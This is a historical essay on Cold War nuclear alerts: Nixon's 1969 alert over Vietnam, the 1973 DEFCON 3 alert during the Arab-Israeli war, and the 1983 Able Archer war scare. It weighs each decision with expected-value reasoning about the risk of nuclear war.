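Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press its ally North Vietnam for concessions at the Paris peace talks. He believed that frightening an opponent could work because he had been vice-president under Eisenhower, who was convinced that a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War. State Department officials searched the files in 1965 but found no record of a warning as specific as Eisenhower remembered.

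Nixon's version, known as the madman theory, was that a leader could get his way by seeming willing to use extreme force. Burr and Kimball (2015) quote Kissinger saying in 1972 that the other side should think "we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. In terms of the break-even rule, the aim is to raise the opponent's estimate of the chance of war if he concedes nothing, so that conceding looks worthwhile. But the things that make a threat believable, such as armed bombers in the air, also raise the actual risk of war by making an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

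During the summer Nixon warned Hanoi that he would take drastic measures if there was no progress by 1 November. Kissinger's staff drew up plans to mine North Vietnam's harbours and bomb its cities. One paper also listed nuclear attacks on three mountain passes into Laos and on the railways to China. On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger during a meeting with Dobrynin, who was still the Soviet ambassador. They had arranged the call so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that the train had left the station. Days later Nixon dropped the bombing plan, partly because large anti-war protests were due that autumn. He ordered a nuclear alert instead.

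### The alert and its dangers

The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cabled the bomber force that the measures should be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. Crews stopped training flights so that more bombers could stand ready, the navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could, and an American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship in the western Pacific. From 27 to 30 October, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) shows that the commanders did not know the purpose of the orders they carried out.

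Neither Nixon nor Kissinger is known to have estimated the chance that the alert would lead to war. They evidently thought it was low, because they wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without becoming frightened. Pentagon planners did consider some of the dangers and rejected extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the risk of an incident.

They also found that the alert would overlap with High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which officers practised sending orders to use nuclear weapons. A defence intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice order while watching real bombers get ready, which could "cause a hazardous situation". Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused. Laird then limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area. This removed much of the danger, but some probably remained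 because the Soviets knew about the exercise.

The White House also could not be sure that its forces would do exactly what it had ordered. Sagan and Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that officers resisted or ignored some of the orders and carried out others more vigorously than Nixon intended. Nixon therefore lacked the fine control needed to send a signal that was noticeable but harmless.

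The crisis between Moscow and Beijing made a misunderstanding more likely. Lin put China's missiles on alert five days after the American measures began. Officials in Washington had recommended raising the alert level of American forces if the Soviets attacked China with nuclear weapons, so Soviet officers who saw bombers being prepared could have concluded that the Americans expected such an attack or meant to take China's side. If Chinese leaders had noticed the alert, they could have taken it as proof that Washington was about to join Moscow. On 29 September, Kissinger had written to Nixon about a possible Soviet strike, but it is unclear whether he connected it with the alert.

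The evidence that Nixon ordered the alert because of Vietnam is much stronger than the evidence that he did so to deter a Soviet attack on China, as some writers have suggested. The State Department's official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2011), says that the record offers "no definitive explanation". But the orders sent to the Pentagon on 9 October mentioned readiness for events around 1 November, the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. On 17 October Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Kissinger was sending signals around the world "to try to jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam.

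In 2010 a Chinese magazine reported that Kissinger had threatened Moscow with nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet targets if the Soviet Union attacked China. Gerson rejects the story because American officials had decided to stay neutral and the archives contain no record of such a threat.

### How little the alert achieved

Kissinger was hopeful at first, thinking that Dobrynin's mid-October request to see Nixon might be a "big break" on Vietnam. But the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests*, written on 27 October, found only a few Soviet-bloc military moves unusual enough to be possible responses. Some Soviet ships in the Red Sea had changed course, but other exercises and crises made even these few moves hard to interpret. Hanoi did not give way. Burr and Kimball describe the failure as a turning point, after which Nixon settled for a slower withdrawal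 while building up the South Vietnamese army.

The Soviet threats against China had far more effect than the American alert, probably because Soviet troops had been killing Chinese soldiers and Soviet officials had asked foreign governments about a specific attack. The American alert involved no fighting and no stated demand, so Soviet analysts who noticed it would have had to work out for themselves that it was about Vietnam.

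### What Mao and Nixon should have asked

Mao had reason to send China's leaders out of Beijing even if he thought a Soviet attack unlikely. Their leaving could not make an attack much less likely, but it would make one less harmful. Suppose that losing the whole leadership at once would have been as bad as a million deaths. Even with a one in a thousand chance of a strike, the expected loss would have equaled 1,000 deaths, and sending the leaders to other cities surely did less harm than that.

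The national mobilisation was far more expensive, and harder to justify if the risk of attack was small. China moved elite troops north, formed new tank divisions and dug shelters throughout the country. But the mobilisation order of 28 August also dissolved the political groups that had been fighting one another in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of upheaval since 1966, and required them to hand in their weapons. Because the war scare also helped Mao at home, we cannot infer from his spending how great he thought the danger was. Lin's order to the missile forces is the hardest measure to defend, because Moscow might have detected the preparations and struck first.

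Nixon had much less to gain from his alert than Mao had from protecting his government. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the alert had a one in a hundred chance of producing Soviet pressure on Hanoi, and that this pressure would have saved 50,000 lives by shortening the war. The expected gain was 500 lives. If a nuclear war would have killed 200 million people, the alert was worth ordering only if it raised the chance of one by less than one in 400,000. The alert may have been that safe, but a president would need very good evidence to be confident of that, and Kissinger had pressed on when Laird wanted to wait for the exercise to end.

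## 1973: the American alert during the Middle East war

American nuclear forces went on alert again in October 1973, this time on an order issued while Nixon was asleep. On 6 October Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel to win back land they had lost in the 1967 war. The Soviet Union flew weapons to the Arab armies and the United States to Israel. After early defeats the Israelis took the offensive, and by 20 October they were close to surrounding Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 soldiers on the eastern bank of the Suez Canal. Henry Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, went to Moscow and agreed on a ceasefire for the evening of 22 October. Israel kept fighting and finished surrounding the Third Army. On 24 October Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, called for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire. That evening Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet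 leader, wrote to Nixon that if the Americans would not act jointly, he would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

Kissinger had helped to cause the problem. According to the Pentagon's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (OSD Historical Office), he stopped in Tel Aviv on his way home and told the Israelis that Washington would not protest violently if something happened during the night. *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Quandt, 2023) cites an Israeli cable of 23 October in which Kissinger promised not to press Israel to return to the 22 October lines. Brezhnev was largely right to suspect that Kissinger had gone back on the Moscow agreement.

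### The meeting in the Situation Room

Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, read Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger over the telephone at 9.35 p.m. Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, now the White House chief of staff, whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Nixon was in a bad state. Four days earlier he had ordered the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor, and Democrats in Congress were calling for his impeachment. That evening he had told Kissinger that his enemies wanted to kill him and he might "physically die". Kissinger thought that if he told Nixon about the letter too soon, the president "would just start charging around".

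Kissinger ran the meeting, which began at about 10.40 p.m. in the White House. The others were James Schlesinger, the defence secretary; Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; William Colby, the director of the CIA; and two of Kissinger's staff, Brent Scowcroft and Jonathan Howe. Haig came and went. None of them held elected office, and the country had no vice-president, because Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks earlier and the Senate had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford.

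Moorer thought the Soviets had prepared their threat in advance. Seven of their airborne divisions were on alert, and their airlift to the Arab armies had suddenly stopped, which could mean the planes were waiting to carry troops. Schlesinger wondered whether the Soviets only wanted to pressure the Americans. Kissinger said the Soviets could land 5,000 or 6,000 men and take credit for stopping the Israelis. If they did, he said, the Americans should consider telling Israel to attack the Third Army. Moorer warned that this would give the Soviets a justification for intervening.

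Within about an hour the group decided to raise American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. The DEFCON (defence readiness condition) scale runs from 5, for normal peacetime, to 1, for war that is under way or imminent. American forces had not been so ready for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban crisis. Moorer sent the order at 11.41 p.m. Because the group feared that Moscow might not notice the alert in time, it also sent an aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and told an airborne division to prepare to move.

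Haig told Nixon about the alert in the morning, and Nixon approved it. Two days after the alert, Nixon told reporters that he had ordered it "shortly after midnight", but Moorer had already sent the order by then. Schlesinger remembered Haig returning to the room with the president's decisions, but the OSD Historical Office concludes that either Haig was pretending to have them or Schlesinger misremembered.

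### A decision without odds

The official history records no odds from anyone at the meeting, either for a Soviet landing or for nuclear war. Kissinger talked as if a landing was a serious prospect. He told Haig beforehand that he did not think the Soviets "would have taken on a functioning president", and he later wrote that they had been planning the move as well as threatening it. When Brezhnev sent a calm answer on 25 October, the ambassador, Dobrynin (1973), noted in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* that Kissinger had hoped for one but "was not completely sure of it". That could mean slight worry or real fear. Schlesinger told the press that the signs had "suggested the possibility" of a Soviet move and that the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation", but he was trying to calm the public.

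The group did discuss fighting the Soviets, and Moorer called the Middle East "the worst place in the world" for such a war because the United States could not count on its allies there. He was worried about how to fight it, and there is no sign that anyone asked how likely it was to turn nuclear. According to *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995), leaders on each side were confident that the other feared war, so Washington could alert its forces without fear of escalation. That confidence was a reasonable basis for thinking that Brezhnev would not choose to start a war, but a poor reason for not asking how much risk the alert itself would add.

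The officials also had to consider nuclear weapons in the region. American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship, apparently with nuclear cargo, on its way to Egypt. JTA reports that the historian Tim Naftali found this in declassified CIA briefings. JTA presents the ship as the reason for the alert, but it was probably an extra worry at most, since Moorer's recorded evidence was about troops and transport planes. Schlesinger later said he had been concerned about warheads for Egypt's Scud missiles but thought it a "low probability".

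Israel had nuclear weapons too. Quandt, then on the National Security Council staff, recalls an intelligence report from about 8 October that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on a higher alert. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan wanted the cabinet to discuss exploding a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to let him bring in an expert to brief the cabinet. Quandt heard no discussion of the missile report at any meeting he attended. If he remembers correctly, the Americans paid little attention to what may have been the most likely way for nuclear weapons to be used in the war.

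### The Politburo leaves the alert unanswered

The Politburo met in the Kremlin at 11.30 the next morning, Moscow time. Victor Israelyan, a department head in the Soviet foreign ministry, attended and described the discussion twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert almost at once. The Americans had not explained it, and if Israelyan has the time right, the meeting began about an hour before the American reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy in Washington.

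Brezhnev was indignant and could not see what the alert had to do with his letter. He thought he had mainly proposed joint action, and he asked why the Americans thought he was threatening them. His question is hard to take at face value, because according to the OSD Historical Office he had himself added the threat to act alone, as a bluff. But he clearly had not expected the United States to respond by putting its nuclear forces on alert.

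Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, thought the Soviet Union should have answered "mobilization with mobilization". Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men in Ukraine and the northern Caucasus, and argued that Soviet troops should occupy the Golan Heights to save Syria. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected that sending troops would mean a confrontation with the United States, and Kosygin rejected the idea absolutely. Even Grechko admitted that the army was not ready to act immediately. Brezhnev then suggested not responding. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of his colleagues gladly agreed.

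Israelyan thinks the Soviet leaders stayed calm mainly because nobody had prepared for a war. He adds that a mobilisation would have spoiled the "World Congress of Peaceloving Forces", where Brezhnev was due to speak and for which more than 3,000 delegates were arriving in Moscow.

Nobody can check his quotations against published minutes, but the Soviets' next actions support his account. In his reply to Nixon, Brezhnev complained that Israel was still bombing, announced that he had sent 70 observers to Cairo and did not mention the alert. His ambassador, Dobrynin, had wanted a less restrained response. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) advised Moscow that day to accept joint observers but publicly accuse the White House of whipping up "military (nuclear) psychosis".

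### What Moscow would not fight for

No Soviet leader gave odds either. Kosygin told the Politburo that the Americans would not start a war and that Moscow had "no reason to start it", which amounts to a very low estimate of the chance of war as long as Soviet troops stayed at home. Lebow and Stein found that Soviet leaders worried much more that sending troops would lead to a clash with advancing Israelis somewhere between the canal and Cairo, or to an accidental encounter at sea. There is no evidence that they worked out how either would become a nuclear war. They did not want any war with the United States, nuclear or conventional, and would not risk one to rescue an Egyptian army.

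The Politburo's fear of war with the United States was vague, but it was a sensible reason not to send troops. The leaders did not need to know whether sending them carried a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of war. Egypt was a valuable client, but the Soviet Union could survive losing it and had less risky ways to help.

### Did the alert work?

On the night of 24 October Brezhnev threatened to act alone, but by the next afternoon he was offering to work with American observers. The Security Council voted that day to send UN observers and peacekeepers. American and Soviet forces had not fired on each other, and Kissinger told Schlesinger he thought the alert had been a success. On this reading, a few hours of visible preparation prevented a Soviet landing that could have led to a much worse crisis.

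The historian Sergey Radchenko gives this view some support in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, reprinted by Almendron. He uses Soviet documents to describe an exhausted Brezhnev who was mixing sleeping pills with alcohol and taking calls from Cairo in the middle of the night. Besides writing to Nixon, Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider stationing warships off Tel Aviv and letting Egypt fire Soviet-supplied rockets deep into Israel. His colleagues quietly dropped these ideas. Radchenko thinks the alert had a "sobering effect" on Brezhnev.

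Lebow and Stein argue that the alert was "at best irrelevant" because Brezhnev, fearing war, had already ruled out sending troops to Egypt. At worst, it angered and humiliated the Soviet leaders and damaged relations for years. According to Kirkus Reviews, they also argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* that the alert might have escalated the crisis, because a large group in the Kremlin wanted to respond with a Soviet alert.

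Lebow and Stein's case depends partly on interviews with former Soviet officials, who had an obvious reason to deny that they had backed down. Dobrynin had told Moscow on the day itself that it was important not to leave the impression "that we yielded under US pressure". Men who thought like that would later have said they never meant to send troops, whether or not it was true. The lack of military preparation is better evidence, because Grechko admitted it in private while arguing for a tougher response. A small landing might still have been possible, and Brezhnev, in his condition, might have changed his mind. But Lebow and Stein are probably right that the alert prevented little or nothing.

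Kissinger and his colleagues could not know this. They had the letter and the seven divisions Moorer had cited to go on, and they had to judge whether the alert would remove more risk than it added. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they saw a 20 per cent chance of a Soviet landing, and that one landing in fifty would end in nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war was then 0.4 per cent, and an alert that halved the chance of a landing would cut it to 0.2 per cent. But if the alert had a 20 per cent chance of provoking a Soviet counter-alert, and one counter-alert in a hundred led to nuclear war, the chance would go back up to 0.4 per cent. Nobody at the meeting is recorded as weighing the risk of a counter-alert, although Andropov and Grechko argued for something close to one the next morning.

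Brezhnev ignored the alert, but that was probably not the only reason it passed safely. Both sides had kept large forces at high readiness for days in 1962 without going to war, and most of the Politburo opposed fighting in 1973. Hellman, who ranks the Cuban crisis as the greatest danger of the Cold War, still counts 1973 among the events that could have started a slide towards nuclear war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Bunk, calls it "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War, which is compatible with Hellman's ranking.

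The Americans could also have warned Moscow privately before ordering the alert. *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (Dobrynin, 1973) describes Dobrynin's complaint to Haig on 26 October that Kissinger and Scowcroft had telephoned him almost every hour during the night of the 24th, asking that Moscow do nothing until it had Nixon's reply, but had never mentioned the alert. Dobrynin said that a president who really felt threatened would first have told Moscow in private that he might have to begin military preparations. He was defending his government, but his point is a good one. Kissinger wanted to shock the Soviets into backing down, and a private warning would have shocked them less. But it would also have been much less likely to start a contest of mobilisations, and he could still have ordered the alert if it failed.

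At 11.55 p.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, a message went to Sadat in Nixon's name, which Kissinger later described as an attempt to get Egypt to withdraw its invitation to Soviet troops. But Moorer had ordered the alert fourteen minutes earlier, before anyone could see whether this quieter measure would be enough.

Watergate led each government to mistake the other's fear for a calculated move. Kissinger believed that the Soviets were taking advantage of a crippled president. Dobrynin thought that the Americans had created the crisis partly to distract attention from the scandal. On 29 October, Andropov (1973) told Brezhnev in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov* that Nixon was interested in using the Middle East for that purpose.

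### What each side gave up

Brezhnev dropped his threat to send troops and did not mobilise in response to the alert. The Americans refused to send troops alongside the Soviets, but The Harvard Crimson (1973) reported that they reluctantly agreed to send unarmed observers. The United States also ended the alert.

The larger American concession was to put pressure on Israel. On 26 October the CIA (1973) reported that the Third Army was still cut off but showed no sign of surrendering. Washington strongly urged Israel to let food and water through, and the army survived. Haig reported that Schlesinger wanted to go further and fly in supplies on American aircraft because "we could not let people die in the desert". Kissinger rejected the idea. Quandt writes that Israel's own ally denied it a decisive victory on the Egyptian front, so Israel made much of the sacrifice that the settlement required.

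It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Soviet threat. Kissinger already had a reason to save the Third Army, because he wanted Egypt to turn to Washington for a settlement, and a humiliated Sadat would have been less use to him. But if sparing the army suited the United States anyway, pressing Israel on 23 October would have lowered the danger while giving up very little. Kissinger instead encouraged the Israelis to improve their position. By the break-even rule, that was a mistake even if the chance of war was very small, unless a few more miles of Israeli advance were worth a great deal to the United States.

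After Brezhnev's threat, giving way became more damaging, because he might have concluded that threats worked. The United States avoided some of that damage by refusing that night and pressing Israel over the following days, much as Kennedy had through secrecy in 1962. Kissinger was soon telling people that the United States was "in the catbird seat", meaning it had the advantage. Quandt, who worked for him, thinks he gained it through a "highly risky series of steps".

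## 1983: a NATO exercise and the Soviet fear of attack

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and part of the Soviet air force prepared to fight one. Hardly anyone in Washington noticed, whereas in 1962 and 1973 both superpowers knew they were in a crisis. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, and neither side left a numerical estimate of the chance of war.

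### Why Moscow was uneasy

Yuri Andropov, a longtime head of the KGB, became Soviet leader when Brezhnev died in November 1982. Soviet leaders of his generation remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and Andropov had told the Politburo that the KGB's main task was to detect the next one in time. But he did not say he expected one. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which is based largely on East European archives, quotes him telling Erich Mielke, the head of East German state security, in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In June 1983 he told a former American ambassador that war might come through "miscalculation".

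The KGB's programme for spotting an attack was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad were to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, big blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Moscow could then take their reports as a reason to ask for more.

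Miles doubts that RYaN mattered much in 1983. It was still largely a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and the KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". But the KGB had sent instructions to some foreign posts in February 1983, and officers could send alarming reports without a finished computer system.

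The United States was also about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* puts their flight time to Moscow at five to six minutes. Missiles that fast might kill the Soviet leaders before they could order a counterattack, so the leaders had a reason to fire first if war seemed certain.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told Mielke that everything had pointed to a spy plane. He later called this the most dangerous episode of the Cold War in the 1980s.

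### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September a Soviet satellite system, only about a year old, reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly decided that the alarm was false. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes him breaking protocol by not telling his superiors. In Miles's account, however, the General Staff accepted his conclusion straight away, so several officers shared his judgement.

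Petrov had to weigh two unlikely explanations for the alarm, an American attack and a fault in the system. Suppose that a real attack would always set off the alarm, and that the system gave a false alarm on one night in a thousand. An officer who had put the chance of an attack that night at one in 100,000 should raise his estimate to about 1 per cent after the alarm. If he had started at one in a hundred, he should raise it to 91 per cent. The same alarm is therefore more likely to lead to war when officers already fear an attack.

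In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos (2025) treats the incident as a case of nuclear luck, but Petrov's doubt was also well reasoned. Miles argues that the generals would not have accepted his doubt so readily if they had seriously expected an attack. This is a good argument about those officers in September, but we cannot infer from it what others thought in November.

### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

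Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO officers practised requesting and passing on orders to use nuclear weapons. It followed a series of much larger manoeuvres with real troops. In the 1983 script, wars in the Middle East spread to Europe and Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO fired nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe and, when that did not stop the invasion, launched an all-out attack.

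The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four components of the exercise that earlier exercises had lacked, though many accounts have called it routine. A British report of March 1984, quoted there, describes new message formats and a new opening. NATO's imaginary forces moved from normal readiness to general alert one step at a time, instead of starting at general alert as in earlier years, so anyone listening would have heard what sounded like preparations for war.

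On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, described the alert in a January 1989 memorandum, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war scare reprints. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it at thirty minutes' readiness, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied throughout East Germany. One squadron got permission to fly without its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts thought the squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

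A month later the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units facing central Europe had stopped flying. American intelligence took a week to notice, partly because 7 November was a Soviet national holiday.

Two CIA officials who commented on the memorandum wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a similar alert. Miles found that some missile bases did raise their readiness, but not to the level required for war, and that their officers were told it was because of the holiday.

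### What General Perroots advised

Perroots read the first report on the morning of 5 November. He told General Billy Minter, who commanded the American air forces in Europe, that the Soviets were probably reacting to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of his own aircraft. Perroots said they should keep watching, because there was not enough evidence to justify raising the alert. Minter did not raise it, and several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

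Perroots did not yet know about the 4th Air Army. In 1989 he wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that reviews intelligence for the White House, later called his decision "fortuitous if ill-informed".

The missing report could have led Perroots either to raise the alert or to wait. Soviet preparations to use nuclear weapons were a reason to get American aircraft ready before the Soviets could destroy them on the ground. But if the Soviets were arming their planes because they expected an attack, real American preparations would have looked like the start of one. Gordievsky said that KGB analysts expected the West to attack from a particular stage of alert, and NATO forces were simulating that stage. Perroots needed to know that the Soviets feared an attack, as well as that they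 were arming their planes, to see that waiting was safer.

The report Perroots received was true, and he accepted it but judged that it did not mean war. His case differs from that of Petrov, who rejected a false report, though The Conversation pairs the two as officers who ignored a warning.

### Two American verdicts

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on the war scare. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and repeated this in August. They thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda against Reagan's policies and the new missiles, and that each unusual military step had its own ordinary explanation. They also argued that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than a few air units. This was their best argument, but they did not say what precautions they would have expected.

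The advisory board disagreed in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on ...". The National Security Archive (2015) highlighted that sentence when it published the report after a twelve-year fight for its release. The board was less certain than the sentence suggests. Miles points out that it found the depth of Soviet concern over the exercise "difficult to gauge".

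The board's criticism of the agencies' method was stronger than its own account of Soviet thinking. The agencies had given Reagan a single confident forecast and explained away the facts that did not fit, though they admitted in the same estimate that they had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets had assessed NATO's exercises. The board wanted them to set out the alternatives and compare the risks of each.

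That criticism holds even if the 1984 estimate was right. If the analysts were 90 per cent sure that the fear was propaganda, a 10 per cent chance that it was real would still have justified easy precautions, such as moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday, as Perroots proposed, or warning Moscow about it in advance, which some American officials were considering by March 1984. A president told only that his analysts "believe strongly" that there is no danger has little reason to do either.

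### The case against a war scare

Much of the story depends on Gordievsky's account. He said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, which might mean that preparations for a first strike had begun. No such telegram has turned up in the archives, and KGB officials who were then in Washington do not remember one. Gordievsky never believed that the West was about to attack, and thought the alarm might have been a political manoeuvre inside the Soviet system. But he knew nothing about the Soviet air force's alert, which is therefore separate evidence that somebody in the Soviet armed forces was worried.

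The Politburo's actions are the best evidence for Miles's view. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it mostly discussed the economy, and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed over the border. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was lost, so it would surely have met if its members had expected a nuclear attack. Andropov was very ill and could have consulted his advisers from his sickbed, but his guards recalled no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member who was close to Andropov, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

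The Soviets also had good intelligence on NATO. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear command channels and believed they would recognise a real order to fire.

Miles's argument from timing is weaker. He says the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have kept it going. But elsewhere in the article he says the exercise's nuclear phase began on 7 November. Perroots also recalled that on about the 9th, aerial or satellite pictures showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany.

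Many of Miles's witnesses are former Soviet officials who spoke years later and may not have wanted to admit that an exercise had scared them. Some Soviet officials sounded more worried at the time. According to the National Security Archive, Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, warned just after Able Archer that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment" for an attack. His warning could have been propaganda, but that explains less well why a confidential General Staff article repeated it for Soviet officers in February 1984.

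The evidence as a whole suggests that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week, though some commanders prepared in case one came. This reading is closer to the board's cautious wording than to the popular story that Moscow nearly launched a first strike. It still leaves some risk of war, because an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could have had an accident, or its crew could have reacted to an American alert.

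### Where the argument stands

The Perroots memorandum became public only in February 2021, after Miles's article had appeared. Miles was still calling the scare a myth a month later, in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021). The State Department has since removed the memorandum and the pages around it from its official history, after a court allowed the CIA to withhold the original. The National Security Archive republished the removed material in November 2025 with a CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected nuclear war to begin. The CIA analysts admitted that they did not know how far the war scare was "a real fear of imminent nuclear war" and how far parts of the Soviet security services had used it for their own ends. But they thought the Pershing II gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it believed NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

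Michael Dobbs's history *The Six Minute War* (2026) treats the danger as real. In *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of the book, Lewis (2026) suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side, and notes that Dobbs spends little time answering the sceptics. The dispute therefore remains open. Most of the newer documents are American, and Miles's main complaint was that American opinions about Soviet fear cannot prove it existed. The intercepts are harder to dismiss because they record orders to Soviet units, but they do not show what the Politburo thought.

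Hellman quotes Robert Gates, a senior CIA official in 1983, who later called Able Archer potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War.

### A danger only one side could see

Lewis contrasts 1983 with 1962, when leaders in both capitals sensed the danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev could bargain because each knew that the other wanted a way out. In November 1983 there was no dispute or demand to negotiate over. Perroots recalled "no particular feeling of tension" in Europe beyond the usual, and American intelligence gave the Soviet reaction little immediate attention.

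Washington had taken some account of Soviet fears. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. This was a sensible precaution with almost no downside.

Under the break-even rule, an American who saw no chance of war had no reason to concede anything. But if some Soviet commanders really feared an attack, their fear was the main source of danger, and the United States could have reduced it by telling them about the exercise in advance or changing its date.

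### Why Reagan changed his approach

Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them, "without being in any way soft on them", that nobody intended to attack. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been discussing a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for dialogue and smaller nuclear arsenals. The National Security Archive also quotes his conclusion that "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to explore this with Soviet leaders face to face.

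This change was more likely a response to the general signs of Soviet fear that had been reaching Reagan throughout 1983 than to Able Archer. The diary entry does not mention the exercise, and the dates do not fit well. The report of nuclear preparations reached American intelligence in December, and the British report on Able Archer followed in March, after the speech.

Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, denied in 1988 that even those signs had changed American policy. He recalled Reagan saying that the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid. By his account, Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. The National Security Archive thinks the diary contradicts McFarlane's account. It does on one point, because it shows that Reagan wanted to reassure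 the Soviets in November 1983 rather than ignore their fears. But he could have wanted to reassure them while following a long-term plan. McFarlane may also have made the policy sound more deliberate than it was.

Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate war and worried more about the balance of power in five or ten years. If Reagan accepted this assessment, his reason for giving the January speech was not a belief that war had nearly broken out.

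Reagan had other reasons to fear nuclear war. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a town in Kansas, which left him "greatly depressed". At about the time of the exercise, he had his first briefing on the American nuclear war plans. According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, officials told him that even a winnable war would kill at least 60 million people. He also disliked how little time he would have to decide. Indigo's *The Six Minute War*, a bookseller's page for Dobbs's history, quotes his memoirs on having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". The film and the briefing made the harm from a war more vivid, and evidence of Soviet fear suggested that war was more likely than he had assumed, so he had more reason to improve relations.

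In his "evil empire" speech, Reagan had already spoken of one day eliminating nuclear weapons. He was also running for re-election in 1984, which gave him a reason to sound less warlike. But he had trouble finding a Soviet leader to negotiate with, because Andropov died that February and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died in March 1985. Gorbachev took over, and he and Reagan held their first summit that November, a month after Gordievsky's fuller report began circulating among American intelligence officials. In 1987 they signed a treaty to scrap the Pershing IIs and the Soviet missiles that the Pershings were meant to counter.

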